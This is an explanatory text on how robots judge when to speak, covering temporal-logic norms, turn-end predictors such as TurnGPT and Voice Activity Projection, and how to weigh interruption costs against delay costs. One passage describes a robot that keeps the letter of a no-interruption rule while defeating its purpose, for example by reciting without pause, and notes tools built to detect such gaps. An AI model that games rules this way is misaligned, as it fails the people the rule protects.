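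Counting the seconds in which the robot and a visitor talk at once may be simpler than using logic, but the count does not show who gave way. Suppose the robot interrupts a visitor and, after one second of overlap, falls silent and lets the visitor finish. Another time, the visitor falls silent after one second and the robot carries on. The count is one second both times, but only in the second case has the robot broken the rule about stopping. The six-state model distinguishes the two cases because the visitor has the floor at the end of the first and the robot has it at the end of the second. A count also favours a robot that makes people give up quickly, and it rises when a visitor interrupts the robot, which is not a breach by the robot.

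Other repairs happen after the overlap ends. If the visitor has given up, the robot should invite her to go on before it turns to anyone else. Let *A* mean that the robot invites her to go on and *N* that it turns to another visitor. With U for "until", the rule is G((*H* ∧ *R* ∧ ¬*D*) → (¬*N* U *A*)). After an unexcused cut-in, the robot must eventually invite her to go on, and it must not turn to another visitor until it has. The invitation does not change the number of overlapping seconds.

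### What the robot has to keep track of

The robot can follow the rule against cut-ins using only the present state of the floor, but other norms depend on the past. Porfirio and colleagues' list includes never greeting the same person twice, which they write as a formula meaning that once a greeting has ended, another never begins. That works for an interaction with one person. Over a whole day at the desk, it would allow the robot to greet only the first visitor, because the formula has no term for a person.

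The remedy is to add a variable, so that the rule applies separately to each person *p*. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes an agent that plans using a temporal logic with such variables. The agent can also tell a user which rules it follows and accept changes to them in ordinary English. Variables increase what the robot, or whoever checks it, has to record. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot at a party that must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack and must not serve alcohol to minors. To deliver a drink, the robot needs the locations of the drinks and guests. To check the rule, a program also needs each guest's identity and age and a list of what that guest has already received.

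Queues also depend on other people's positions and claims. For every two people *p* and *q*, if *p* is ahead of *q* and still waiting, the robot must not serve *q*. The robot can often see who is ahead, but a man on crutches may sit down by the wall after the woman behind him agrees to keep his place. He is still ahead of her, though nothing in the current scene shows it, so a robot that did not hear the agreement will serve her first and break the norm.

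Some household norms depend on what people own or know. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, test robots in simulated homes where a resident may ask for "my cup" when there are several similar cups. In another scene, a man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, and the robot must not reveal it, hint at it or lie when she asks about it. A program can check the cup from the record, since it needs only the object's final place or holder. Whether a sentence hints at the slideshow depends on its meaning, so a language model judges it. Of the 750 scored episodes, 273, more than a third, need this kind of judgment. The model agreed with the majority of three human raters on about 90% of a sample of items, about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

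### Keeping a rule and missing its point

Arnold and Scheutz object, in *Understanding the Spirit of a Norm* (2023), that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its spirit, and that earlier work on machine ethics, whether based on logic or on data, had not dealt with this. The reception robot could comply with G(*H* → ¬*R*) by reciting the parking rules without a pause, so that the visitor never gets a chance to speak, or by driving off while she is still talking. Both defeat the purpose of the rule, which is to let people say what they came to say and have someone listen.

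A robot can also break a rule against interrupting while still serving the rule's purpose. Suppose a visitor says "I'm here to see the physio… the physio…", and the robot supplies "physiotherapist". The robot has interrupted her, because she had not finished her turn, but she may well be grateful.

The engineer can answer part of the objection by writing down bad outcomes as well as rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) calls a set of rules insufficient if a robot can follow all of them and still do something undesirable, and the tool of the same name searches for such cases. If the engineer enters "a visitor leaves without ever having had the floor", the tool should find the robot that recites the parking rules, and the engineer can then require the robot to release the floor at least every 15 seconds. That rule might stop the robot from reading out evacuation instructions in full. If the engineer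 had listed reading them in full as something the robot must remain able to do, the check for such abilities would reveal the conflict.

These checks cover only the outcomes that someone has thought to write down, so they are incomplete in the same way as the reward function. Arnold and Scheutz would combine common-sense inference with learning from data so that a robot could work out what a norm is for. For now, written rules are much easier to correct than a trained network. When a visitor complains that the robot never let her speak, the engineer can find the rule that permitted this and change it.

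## Perceiving who holds the floor and who is being addressed

The rule against cut-ins, G(*H* → ¬*R*), depends on *H*, the proposition that a person holds the floor. No sensor measures *H*. When a visitor says "I'd like to change my appointment" and falls silent, she may have finished or may be about to add "to Thursday". It can also be unclear whom she is talking to. "Do you have the letter?" may be a question for the robot or for her husband. If it is for her husband, a robot that answers takes his turn.

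The robot can only form a belief about who holds the floor and who is being addressed. A belief assigns a probability to each possibility, given everything the robot has sensed so far. If the robot believes with probability *b* that the visitor still holds the floor, and the penalty for cutting in is *λ*, then starting to speak now brings an expected penalty of *λb*. How small *b* should be before the robot speaks depends on how *λ* compares with the penalty for delay.

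### How much a silence reveals

In *MuVAP*, Qi and Skantze (2026) measured silences in unscripted conversations from online video. Between two people, the median gap was 0.39 seconds and the median pause within a turn was 0.50 seconds. A quarter of the pauses lasted longer than 1.01 seconds.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probabilities to the visitor having finished and to her pausing. If she has finished, the silence lasts until the robot speaks. If she is pausing, there is a 50% chance that she resumes within 0.50 seconds and a 75% chance that she resumes within 1.01 seconds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has finished is 67% after half a second of silence (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5)) and 80% after a second (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25)). A robot that relied on silence alone and always answered after a second would therefore interrupt her with one in five of its replies.

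Other evidence changes the robot's starting probability that the visitor has finished. If she stopped after "I have an appointment at", the probability might start at 5%, and a second of silence would raise it only to 17%. After a complete question, it might start at 90% and reach 92% in about a quarter of a second. These figures make the simplifying assumption that the words before a pause don't affect its length.

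### Cues that a turn is ending

Wording is the most obvious cue, but it is often ambiguous. In an example from Skantze and Irfan, a customer orders a burger, then fries, then a milkshake, and the order could have ended after any of the three.

Prosody (the pitch, loudness and timing of speech) can help in such cases. A flat pitch or a filler such as "uh" suggests that the speaker will go on. *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* reviews earlier findings that speakers usually look away while they hold the floor and look at a listener as they finish. Looking away again, or continuing a gesture, discourages listeners from starting.

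Cues also vary between languages and cultures, so Bae and Bennett (2025), in *Multimodal Transformer Models for Turn-taking Prediction*, tested their game-playing avatar with both English and Korean speakers.

### TurnGPT: predicting the end of a turn from words

TurnGPT uses words alone. Ekstedt and Skantze (2020), in *TurnGPT*, started with GPT-2, a language model that gives a probability for every possible next word in a text. They trained it further on written and spoken dialogues with a marker at each change of speaker, so that it learned to predict the marker like any other word. They also removed punctuation and capital letters, which a speech recogniser may not supply. A robot can use the model as follows:

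1. A speech recogniser transcribes the visitor's words so far.
2. TurnGPT takes these words and the earlier conversation, and computes a probability for every possible next word and for the marker.
3. The robot uses the marker's probability as an estimate that the turn is complete.

Nobody has to label possible turn endings by hand, because TurnGPT learns to assign a high probability to a speaker change wherever one often occurs. Whether a turn sounds complete also depends on the earlier conversation. "Yesterday" at the start of a story is incomplete, while "tomorrow" is a complete answer to "When will you meet again?" An older type of network gave a fairly high probability of a speaker change after both words, but TurnGPT distinguished them.

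TurnGPT had a balanced accuracy of 82.3% on spoken conversations, against 74.8% for the older network. Balanced accuracy averages the share of real speaker changes that a model detects and the share of other places that it correctly rules out, so guessing scores 50%. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ekstedt and Skantze chose the decision thresholds that worked best on the test data. TurnGPT also has no information about pitch or silence, so it cannot determine whether the customer who has ordered a burger is about to add fries.

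### Voice Activity Projection: forecasting who will speak

Voice Activity Projection, or VAP, uses sound instead. Ekstedt and Skantze (2022), in *Voice Activity Projection*, trained a network that repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It takes in the recent speech of both parties.
2. It divides the next two seconds into four intervals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds.
3. It treats each party as either speaking or silent in each interval. This gives eight yes-or-no values and so 2⁸ = 256 possible futures.
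4. It assigns a probability to each future.

Training compares each forecast with what the speakers went on to do, so it too needs no hand-made labels.

The network forecasts whole futures because separate forecasts for each interval would lose information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the visitor will carry on alone and a 50% chance that the robot will speak alone. Separate forecasts would give each party a 50% chance of speaking in every interval. They would give the same figures if the two were equally likely to talk at once or both stay silent. In Ekstedt and Skantze's tests, forecasting whole futures improved backchannel prediction most, but made no significant difference to predicting whether the speaker would change after a silence.

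Ekstedt and Skantze (2022), in *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?*, altered recordings of speech and found that the forecasts of Voice Activity Projection (VAP) models depended on several aspects of prosody, including in sentences designed so that prosody mattered.

Adding video to sound slightly improves predictions of who will speak next. Berner, Åström and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multimodal Turn-Taking Cues in Face-to-Face Conversation using Voice Activity Projection*, trained versions of VAP on about 330 hours of face-to-face conversation. With sound alone, VAP predicted whether the speaker would change after a silence with a balanced accuracy of 76.4%. Adding facial movements raised this to 77.5%, and also adding gaze, head, hand and body movements raised it to 78.3%. Speakers smiled more when about to give up the floor and closed their eyes more when about to continue.

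Gaze and head direction did not help without the other visual cues (76.2%). This may be partly because the gaze estimates were noisy when the eyes were partly hidden. The same pairs of people appeared in both training and testing, so a camera could help less with strangers at a reception desk.

### Telling a backchannel from an interruption

If a visitor makes a sound while the robot is talking, the robot should keep talking if the sound is just an "mhm" but stop if she wants the floor. Skantze and Irfan reduce VAP's 256 probabilities to two numbers. *p*<sub>now</sub> indicates who is more likely to speak in the next 0.6 seconds, and *p*<sub>future</sub> does the same for the period from 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead. Both range from 0 for the visitor to 1 for the robot.

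Suppose the visitor starts to make a sound. VAP gives a 70% probability that she will speak for 0.6 seconds before the robot continues alone, and a 30% probability that she will keep talking alone. Then *p*<sub>now</sub> is 0 and *p*<sub>future</sub> is 0.7, so the sound is probably a backchannel. If the percentages are reversed, *p*<sub>future</sub> is 0.3. Skantze and Irfan's robot stops at the next word boundary when both numbers are below 0.4, so it gives way in the second case.

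| Situation | *p*<sub>now</sub> favours | *p*<sub>future</sub> favours | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The visitor has fallen silent | visitor | visitor | She is pausing |
| The visitor has fallen silent | robot | robot | The floor is free |
| The visitor speaks over the robot | visitor | robot | Backchannel |
| The visitor speaks over the robot | visitor | visitor | Interruption |
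| The visitor is talking | robot | visitor | The robot could say "mhm" |

The robot has to decide quickly. Using sound alone, Berner and colleagues' network predicted from the first 0.2 seconds of a new speaker's speech whether it would last at least 1.5 seconds, with 84.1% balanced accuracy. However, the length of speech is an imperfect guide to its purpose. A visitor who says only "No!" probably wants the robot to stop.

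### Why a forecast is not permission

TurnGPT and VAP learn how people behave in conversation, including when they are rude. A high predicted probability that the robot will speak next is therefore evidence that the floor is free, but it does not mean the robot is allowed to speak. *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (2026) likewise treats predicted speech as evidence for a decision.

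Adjusting a predictor's style can change which turns it predicts, even though the user's right to finish stays the same. In *Prompt-Guided Turn-Taking Prediction*, Inoue, Elmers and colleagues (2025) built a version of VAP that accepts written instructions such as "faster" or "calmer". They ran it twice on the same recording of a user. It predicted more turns for the system when the system was told to respond quickly and the user was described as slow and careful than when the two instructions were swapped.

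Training data can also distort a belief. In *RESPOND*, Lee, Andrist and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose after each word whether a listener should give a backchannel, claim the floor or stay silent. In their data from video calls, silence was the right choice about 94% of the time. They discarded most of these examples so that the three choices were equally common in training. This helps a model learn the rarer choices, but it inflates their probabilities. Silence was about 32 times as common as claiming the floor in the original data, so if such a model gives the two equal probability, the real probability of a claim is only about 3%. An engineer who wants to multiply the model's probabilities by a penalty has to correct for this first.

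### A robot that uses both predictors

Skantze and Irfan combined TurnGPT and VAP in Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, and used a language model to write its replies. The robot may take the turn once the user is silent and both VAP numbers have favoured the robot for half a second. If VAP keeps favouring the user, the robot waits up to three seconds, depending on TurnGPT's estimate. When one user said "So…" and paused for a long time, both predictors indicated that the user would continue, and the robot waited.

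The older system, used for comparison, waited for about a second of silence before it began to prepare its reply. It could not be interrupted, and a red light showed when it was not listening. Thirty-nine native English speakers aged 20 to 73 each talked with both systems for seven minutes, once about whether lying is ever acceptable and once about whether a robot should disobey commands. Skantze and Irfan balanced the order of the systems and which topic was paired with each. Afterwards, the participants listened to the recordings and marked where the robot had not let them speak.

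| | New system | Older system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot turns that interrupted the participant | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Median response time | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 27 | 9 |

Three participants had no preference. A system that waits for a shorter silence responds faster but interrupts more, so an improvement on both measures is good evidence that the new system used better information. Having participants mark interruptions is also a good way to measure a social norm, since they could ignore overlaps that did not bother them.

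The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two predictors, however, because the new system also listened while it talked and prepared replies in advance. Participants were also told they could talk to the new system as they would to a person, whereas they had to watch the light on the older one. If they stopped talking because the light turned red, they could mark this as an interruption, so the 16.6% includes more than the times the robot talked over them.

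Participants' preferences were also less one-sided than the measurements. They did not rate the older system as significantly slower, perhaps because a pause seemed natural while the robot chose its next question. Six people said the red light helped them pace the conversation. Some people evidently value a clear signal of when to speak more than a more human manner, and an engineer could add such a signal to the new system.

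### The robot's own delay

A robot that correctly detects the end of a turn may still need time to prepare its reply. In the study, generating a reply and converting it to speech took about 1.5 seconds, so the new system began drafting while the user was still talking. It started a draft whenever TurnGPT gave at least a 20% probability that the turn was complete or 0.2 seconds had passed without a new word. It kept the draft if the user's later words barely changed the meaning, and otherwise started again.

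The response times cluster around three values. Many replies came after about 0.6 seconds, when the robot had recognised the end of the turn and had a reply ready. Others came after about 1.5 seconds, probably because the robot was still preparing its reply. A third group came after about 3 seconds, when both predictors had missed the end of the turn and the robot spoke only because the time limit had expired. Faster software would shorten the 1.5-second delays, but only better perception would shorten the 3-second ones.

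Delay also makes beliefs out of date. The older system sometimes decided that a user had finished, started preparing a reply and then spoke even though the user had resumed speaking. The new system rechecks whether the user has finished once the reply is ready.

### Noise

Participants in Skantze and Irfan's study wore headsets with a microphone close to the mouth, whereas visitors to a clinic have no headset and speak in a noisy reception area. Bae and Bennett point out that speech recognisers often make errors when faced with noise, accents and dialects, and that these errors can lead to bad turn-taking decisions. A robot that relies on a recogniser may therefore interrupt some visitors more than others.

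Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, trained VAP on Japanese conversations with added background noise. They compared its prediction error with that of the ordinary version on recordings of simulated travel-agency conversations. In quiet conditions, the noise-trained version did slightly worse, with an error of 2.48 compared with 2.37. When the speech was only about three times as powerful as the noise, it did much better, with an error of 2.62 compared with 3.17.

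They then put a small robot in a shopping mall to give directions. On one day it used only a cloud-based speech recogniser to detect the end of a turn, and on another it used VAP as well. Adding VAP cut the average response time from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds. VAP decided only 51% of cases, with an average response time of 0.71 seconds, and the recogniser decided the rest. Fifteen visitors rated each system, and those who used the system with VAP found the conversation smoother.

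The robot and a visitor spoke at once 0.35 times per conversation without VAP and 0.34 times with it. The robot became faster without talking over people more often, but the trial does not show that it became better at letting them finish. Each system ran on only one day, so differences between the two days' visitors could have affected the results.

### Whom is the visitor talking to?

With one visitor at the desk, the robot can usually assume that she is talking to it. When her husband joins her, it also has to work out the addressee, the person she is speaking to. If she asks him a question, the first turn-taking rule gives him the right to answer.

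Even people find it difficult to tell who is being addressed and whether the speaker will change. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, showed 12 people recordings of four-person meetings, pausing after each utterance. The viewers identified the addressee correctly 66.6% of the time and predicted correctly whether the speaker would change 75.0% of the time. They were not native English speakers and were watching rather than taking part, so people in the room might do better.

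Gaze was a valuable cue in these meetings. When Fukuda and colleagues gave a text-only language model labels showing where each speaker was looking, its score for predicting the next speaker rose from 51.1 to 67.7 out of 100, but its accuracy on the addressee rose only from 52.3% to 55.0%. Human annotators made these labels, whereas a robot has to extract gaze from video. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next speaker no better with video, sound and the transcript than with the transcript alone. Newer models may make better use of video.

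It can be hard to tell who is being addressed, partly because a remark can be meant for several people to different degrees. In *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label the addressee of each turn in three-person Japanese conversations. The annotators agreed only moderately. In one conversation about a trip to Tokyo, one person asked what they were supposed to do there, a second asked whether they had planned anything, and the third said "shopping". The annotators disagreed about whether this answer to both questions was for one listener or for everyone.

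Mori and colleagues estimated an address level between 0 and 1 for each listener. These levels predicted who would speak next, who would look at the speaker and who would give backchannels better than a yes-or-no label did. In their model, an average listener's chance of speaking next rises from about 32% at level 0 to 58% at level 1, so being addressed is useful but far from decisive evidence about who will speak.

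An address level also differs from a belief. A level of 0.5 means the remark is partly for the robot, while a belief of 0.5 means the robot can't tell whether the remark is for it at all. If the visitor is partly addressing the robot, the robot may be polite to let her husband answer first and then add something. If it can't tell, it may do better to wait for a glance or ask. The estimates do not separate these cases cleanly, because Mori and colleagues inferred the levels from disagreements among annotators, who may themselves have been unsure.

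Forecasting for groups also needs a different method. If a model predicts whether each person will speak in each of four intervals, there are 4,096 possible futures for three people and 65,536 for four. Qi and Skantze's system, MuVAP, avoids this growth by representing only the person who has been speaking most and the person most likely to speak next. It matches voices to faces using one microphone and one camera, which a robot could easily carry. During silences, it predicted the next speaker correctly 66.6% of the time with two people and 50.8% with three, against 50% and 33.3% for random guessing. Some errors may be unavoidable, because when nobody has been selected to speak next, anyone may start, and the people present may not yet have decided who will.

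### What a penalty cannot fix

If two situations produce the same sensor data, a robot has to follow the same policy in both. Suppose the data are the same whether the visitor has finished speaking or is pausing, and each is true half the time. A higher penalty for cut-ins can make the robot wait every time, but it can't make the robot wait only when she is pausing. The robot may learn more by waiting, looking at her face or asking whether she has finished, but each of these takes time and may still leave the answer unclear.

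A constraint has the same problem. If the limit on expected cut-ins is zero and the robot is never certain that the floor is free, it can comply only by staying silent, even when a visitor has asked it a question.

The microphone on the shopping mall robot was off while the robot spoke, so that it would not pick up the robot's own voice. Such a robot cannot hear a visitor who interrupts, so it cannot follow the rule about stopping at once. A large enough penalty might lead it to keep all its replies short, but it would still talk over anyone who interrupted them. An engineer has to give it a way to hear those visitors before it can stop for them.

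## Setting the cost of an interruption against the cost of a delay

When a visitor falls silent, a robot may cut her off if it answers at once, or leave her wondering whether it heard if it waits. Penalizing only cut-ins would push the robot towards silence, because it could avoid the penalty by never speaking. The objective therefore also needs a penalty for delay, and the ratio between the two penalties determines how long the robot waits.

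### A cost for each action

Raux and Eskenazi start from the observation by Sacks and colleagues that people in conversation try to keep both gaps and overlaps short. They use it to put a cost on the robot's actions in each of the six states of the floor:

| State | Free action | Action with a cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USER | wait | start speaking (a cut-in, at a fixed cost) |
| FREE_U, FREE_S | start speaking | wait (the cost grows with the silence) |
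| SYSTEM | keep talking | stop too early (a fixed cost) |
| BOTH_U, BOTH_S | stop | keep talking (the cost can grow with the overlap) |

A robot that cuts in and keeps talking continues to lose points, so these penalties cover both the rule against cutting in and the duty to stop. But the robot loses just as much if it keeps talking after the visitor interrupts it, which is arguably a smaller offence. The penalty for cutting in is also the same at any point in the visitor's turn, though Raux and Eskenazi acknowledge that it might really depend on what she has already said.

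### The waiting rule

When the visitor falls silent, the state is either USER, because she is only pausing, or FREE_U, because she has finished. As before, *b* is the robot's belief that she still holds the floor and *λ* is the cost of a cut-in. Let *t* be the length of the silence so far in seconds. If a gap costs 1 point per second of its length, the expected costs are:

- **Speaking now:** *b* × *λ*
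- **Waiting:** (1 − *b*) × *t*

The robot speaks once the expected cost of waiting exceeds the expected cost of speaking. (One sentence in the paper states this comparison the wrong way round, but the formulas are correct.)

As the silence goes on, *t* grows and *b* falls, because most pauses would have ended by then. Raux and Eskenazi assume that pauses within a turn follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a pause lasts longer than *t* is e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>, where *m* is the average pause. If *p* is the probability at the start of the silence that the turn is over, Bayes' rule gives

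*b* = (1 − *p*)e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup> / (*p* + (1 − *p*)e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>).

Substituting this into the comparison shows that the robot should speak when *t* × e<sup>*t*/*m*</sup> reaches *λ*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose *p* is 0.6, the average pause is 0.5 seconds and a cut-in costs 5 points. The robot then waits about 0.75 seconds. By that time *b* has fallen from 40% to 13%, and both expected costs are about 0.65 points. Other values give the following waits:

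| Cost of a cut-in | Chance at the start that the turn is over | Wait | Pauses within a turn that the robot cuts into |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | none | all |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.75 s | 22% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.2 s | 9% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 s | 55% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.65 s | 4% |

Quadrupling the penalty for an interruption lengthens the robot's wait by less than half a second, because the probability that the speaker is only pausing falls quickly as the silence continues. No finite penalty eliminates interruptions.

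With *p* at 0.9, the robot waits only 0.3 seconds. It cuts into more than half of the pauses at this *p*, but only one in ten of these silences is a pause. Better perception also lets the robot recognise unfinished turns, where *p* might be 0.1 and the wait 1.65 seconds. Suppose a set of silences all had a *p* of 0.6, and a better predictor correctly moves five-eighths of them to 0.9 and the rest to 0.1. With the cost of a cut-in still at 5, the average delay at the end of a turn falls from 0.75 to 0.39 seconds, and the share of pauses that the robot cuts into falls from 22% to 12%. Changing *λ* can improve one of these figures only by worsening the other.

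The rule is a shortcut, because it compares the silence so far with a cut-in now and ignores what the robot might learn by listening a moment longer. If the objective subtracts 5 points for each cut-in and 1 point for each second of delay at the end of a turn, the best wait in the first example is 0.95 seconds rather than the rule's 0.75. The longer wait reduces the average loss only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87 points per silence.

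### A trial on a bus-information line

Raux and Eskenazi tested the rule on a public bus-information telephone line in a North American city. They trained the system's estimate of *p* on 586 recorded calls. The most useful cue was whether the caller's words so far resembled a complete answer. At pauses, classifying turns as finished or unfinished with the model was generally not much better than always guessing the more common answer. But the rule depends on the model's probabilities, which were more accurate.

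Another version of the system could speak before it had detected a pause, because it assigned a fixed cost to waiting during speech and the first 0.2 seconds of silence. This is useful when the caller has almost certainly finished, such as after saying "yes" to "Is this correct?" On the recorded calls, at a cut-in rate of 5%, this version's average delay was 40% shorter than that of a system that always waited for the same length of silence.

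For the live trial, the researchers set the cost of a cut-in at 5,000 and the cost of a gap at 1 per millisecond, which is equivalent to 5 points per cut-in and 1 point per second of gap. Over ten days, the new system handled 171 calls, and a system that waited for 0.555 seconds of silence handled 148. On recorded calls, both settings had produced cut-ins about 6.3% of the time. In live use, the new system responded 0.193 seconds sooner on average. Its cut-in rate was 1.5% lower, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial shows that the rule saved time without adding cut-ins, but not whether 5 was the right cost, because the researchers measured timing and not what callers thought of it.

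Engineers can avoid naming a cost by limiting one kind of error and minimising the other. *JEV-VAD* (2026), which presents a detector for the ends of turns, measures the shortest average wait that keeps cut-offs to 5% or 10%, and the fewest cut-offs possible with an average wait of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) uses a similar measure for Turkish. To interrupt no more than 10% of pauses, a system that relied on silence alone had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn, and a language model trained for the task shortened this by only about 0.1 seconds. Setting a limit still implies a cost. In the worked example, allowing the robot to cut into 9% of pauses gives the same wait as setting the cost at 20.

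### Getting the costs from people

Raux and Eskenazi chose their costs by hand and suggested that experiments with people would be a more principled basis. Bohus and Horvitz (2011) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Decisions about Turns in Multiparty Conversation*. Their system was an on-screen character that played a trivia game with two or three people. When its hand-written rules indicated that a player had given it the floor, it usually spoke at once. Otherwise it waited, in most cases for 3.5 seconds, so that another player could speak.

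Nine annotators watched videos of nine games. Each annotator watched three games, and three annotators judged each game. They identified the system's turn-taking errors and rated each one from 0 ("no error") to 5 ("worst error"). Bohus and Horvitz matched the ratings to the system's decisions and fitted curves that show how the cost of each outcome changes with time:

- **When the system had been given the floor**, the cost rose with the delay. It was higher if another player ended up speaking than if the system did. A collision, in which both started at about the same time, cost no more than losing the floor to another player, which surprised the researchers.
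- **When the system had not been given the floor**, it cost nothing for another player to speak. If the system spoke at once, there was a moderate cost, which fell towards zero the longer it had waited. Collisions cost the most, especially early ones.

The cost of taking someone else's turn here depends on how long that person has left it unused, whereas the cost of a cut-in on the bus line is fixed. The middle of each curve is uncertain. The original system nearly always spoke either at once or after about 3.5 seconds, so the annotators saw few examples in between, and Bohus and Horvitz assumed an S-shaped curve to fill the gap.

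They then designed a policy that, every 0.1 seconds, evaluates each possible time to start speaking, up to 3.5 seconds after the last utterance. For each time, it estimates the probabilities that the system will get the floor, that another player will speak first, and that they will collide, and multiplies each probability by the cost of that outcome. If speaking now has the lowest expected cost, the system speaks. Otherwise, it waits and calculates again. The calculation also allows for the system's delays, which were about 0.7 seconds to detect speech and 0.15 seconds to produce it.

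In one recorded game, a player paused briefly, and the original system started speaking and talked over the player's next words, at an estimated cost of 1.78. The new policy would have initially estimated a 60% probability that the floor was free and planned to speak 1.2 seconds later. It would have detected the player resuming after 0.6 seconds and stayed silent, at a cost of 0.04.

Bohus and Horvitz compared three versions of the system:

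| How it judges whether it has the floor | How it decides when to speak | Mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | Hand-written rules | 0.43 |
| Model learned from data | Hand-written rules | 0.29 |
| Model learned from data | Lowest expected cost | 0.21 |

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from better perception and the rest from better decisions. However, Bohus and Horvitz got these results by re-analysing logs of the original games, and no one played against the new versions. The comparison covers only 33% of the data and leaves out every case in which the original system had taken the floor without a collision, because nobody can know whether a player would have spoken if the system had waited longer. They also scored the versions with the same cost curves that the new policy minimises, which gives that policy an advantage. The figure of 0.21 is therefore accurate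 only if the curves correctly represent what players mind.

### Whose ratings should count

The annotators in this study were watching other people's conversations, so their ratings are useful only if onlookers notice what bothers the people taking part. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* (Templeton, Chang and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that they do, at least for silences. The researchers recorded 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends, who then watched their own conversations and rated from moment to moment how connected they had felt. Strangers felt less connected around gaps of more than two seconds, while friends felt more connected. Three outside raters, who did not know which pairs were friends, also found the strangers' gaps more awkward than the friends' gaps.

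Onlookers disagree more about interruptions. Katherine Hilton, a linguist, played scripted audio clips to 5,000 speakers of American English (Stanford News, *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation*, 2018). When two people in a clip talked at once but agreed with each other, some listeners thought them friendly and engaged, while others considered any simultaneous talk rude. Most people probably fall between the two. Averaging the listeners' ratings would give a moderate penalty for interrupting that is too high for some visitors and too low for others.

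Ratings can also introduce prejudice into the objective. In clips that almost everyone heard as interruptions, male listeners judged a woman who interrupted to be ruder, less friendly and less intelligent than a man reading the same script. Female listeners showed no significant bias. If an engineer used ratings from men like these, a robot with a female voice might get a higher penalty than one with a male voice for the same behaviour. In a dissertation on this research, *What does an interruption sound like?* (2018), Hilton concludes that listeners' judgments depend more on how the two speakers' remarks relate to each other than on how much their speech overlaps. A robot that interrupts to change the subject should therefore probably get a higher penalty than one that interrupts to agree.

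The visitors are the obvious people to ask, but the questions have to cover both interruptions and delays. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the system with the fastest responses and rejected the slowest. This confirms that people dislike delay, but it doesn't show how many seconds of delay are as bad as one interruption.

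An engineer could find that ratio by letting visitors choose between two robots. In the worked example, ten silences consist on average of six finished turns and four pauses. A robot that waits 0.75 seconds causes 4.5 seconds of delay and 0.89 cut-ins over those silences, while one that waits 1.2 seconds causes 7.2 seconds of delay and 0.36 cut-ins. If a visitor likes both robots equally, she finds 2.7 extra seconds of delay as bad as 0.53 extra cut-ins, so for her one cut-in is about as bad as five seconds of delay.

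In current products, developers often decide how to weigh interruptions against delays. OpenAI's guide to its speech interface describes an "eagerness" setting (low, medium or high) that controls how long the system will wait before it responds. Test designers also set penalties. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, gives an agent at most half marks for a turn in which it interrupts the user. It also sets more lenient time limits for replies than human conversation would suggest, because none of the agents evaluated could match the typical human gap of 0.2 seconds. The lenient limits make the test better at distinguishing between today's agents, but they are based on how fast agents can reply rather than on which delays bother users.

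### One cost for every visitor

Even with the same cost for a cut-in, a robot can interrupt visitors who pause for longer more often. Suppose a visitor's pauses average 1 second, but the robot assumes the typical 0.5. With *p* at 0.6 and *λ* at 5, the robot waits 0.75 seconds and cuts into 47% of her pauses, compared with 22% for a typical visitor. If the robot learns her true average, it waits 1.1 seconds but still cuts into 33%. To interrupt her no more often than a typical visitor, it would have to wait 1.5 seconds, which requires doubling the cost of a cut-in to 10.

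This happens with real systems. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, studied an Apple speech system that decides when a user has finished a spoken command. Its threshold was high enough to cut off only 3% of commands from the general population. For 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8% on average, and for seven of them more than half. Lea and colleagues then used recordings from other people who stutter to choose higher thresholds:

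| Threshold suited to | Commands cut off | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

A two-second delay may be worthwhile for someone the system would otherwise keep interrupting, but most other users would find it slow. Being interrupted can also make the next pause worse. One respondent to the researchers' survey said of a smart speaker, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." A fixed penalty per interruption leaves out this effect. People with dementia face a similar problem. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes earlier research in which their short mid-sentence pauses often led voice assistants to start a new turn, which frustrated them.

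Setting costs by age or sex would account for little of the variation among visitors in general. Cavalcanti and Skantze (2025), in *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking*, analysed 10,950 telephone conversations between strangers in the United States. Sex and age each explained less than 1% of the variation in the average gap between turns, while the individual speaker explained about 13% and the particular pair of speakers about 42%. People evidently adjust to each other, so a robot may do better to adapt during a conversation, perhaps with a learned timing policy, than to rely on a visitor's profile. But the robot is half of the pair, and data from human pairs cannot show how people will adjust to it.

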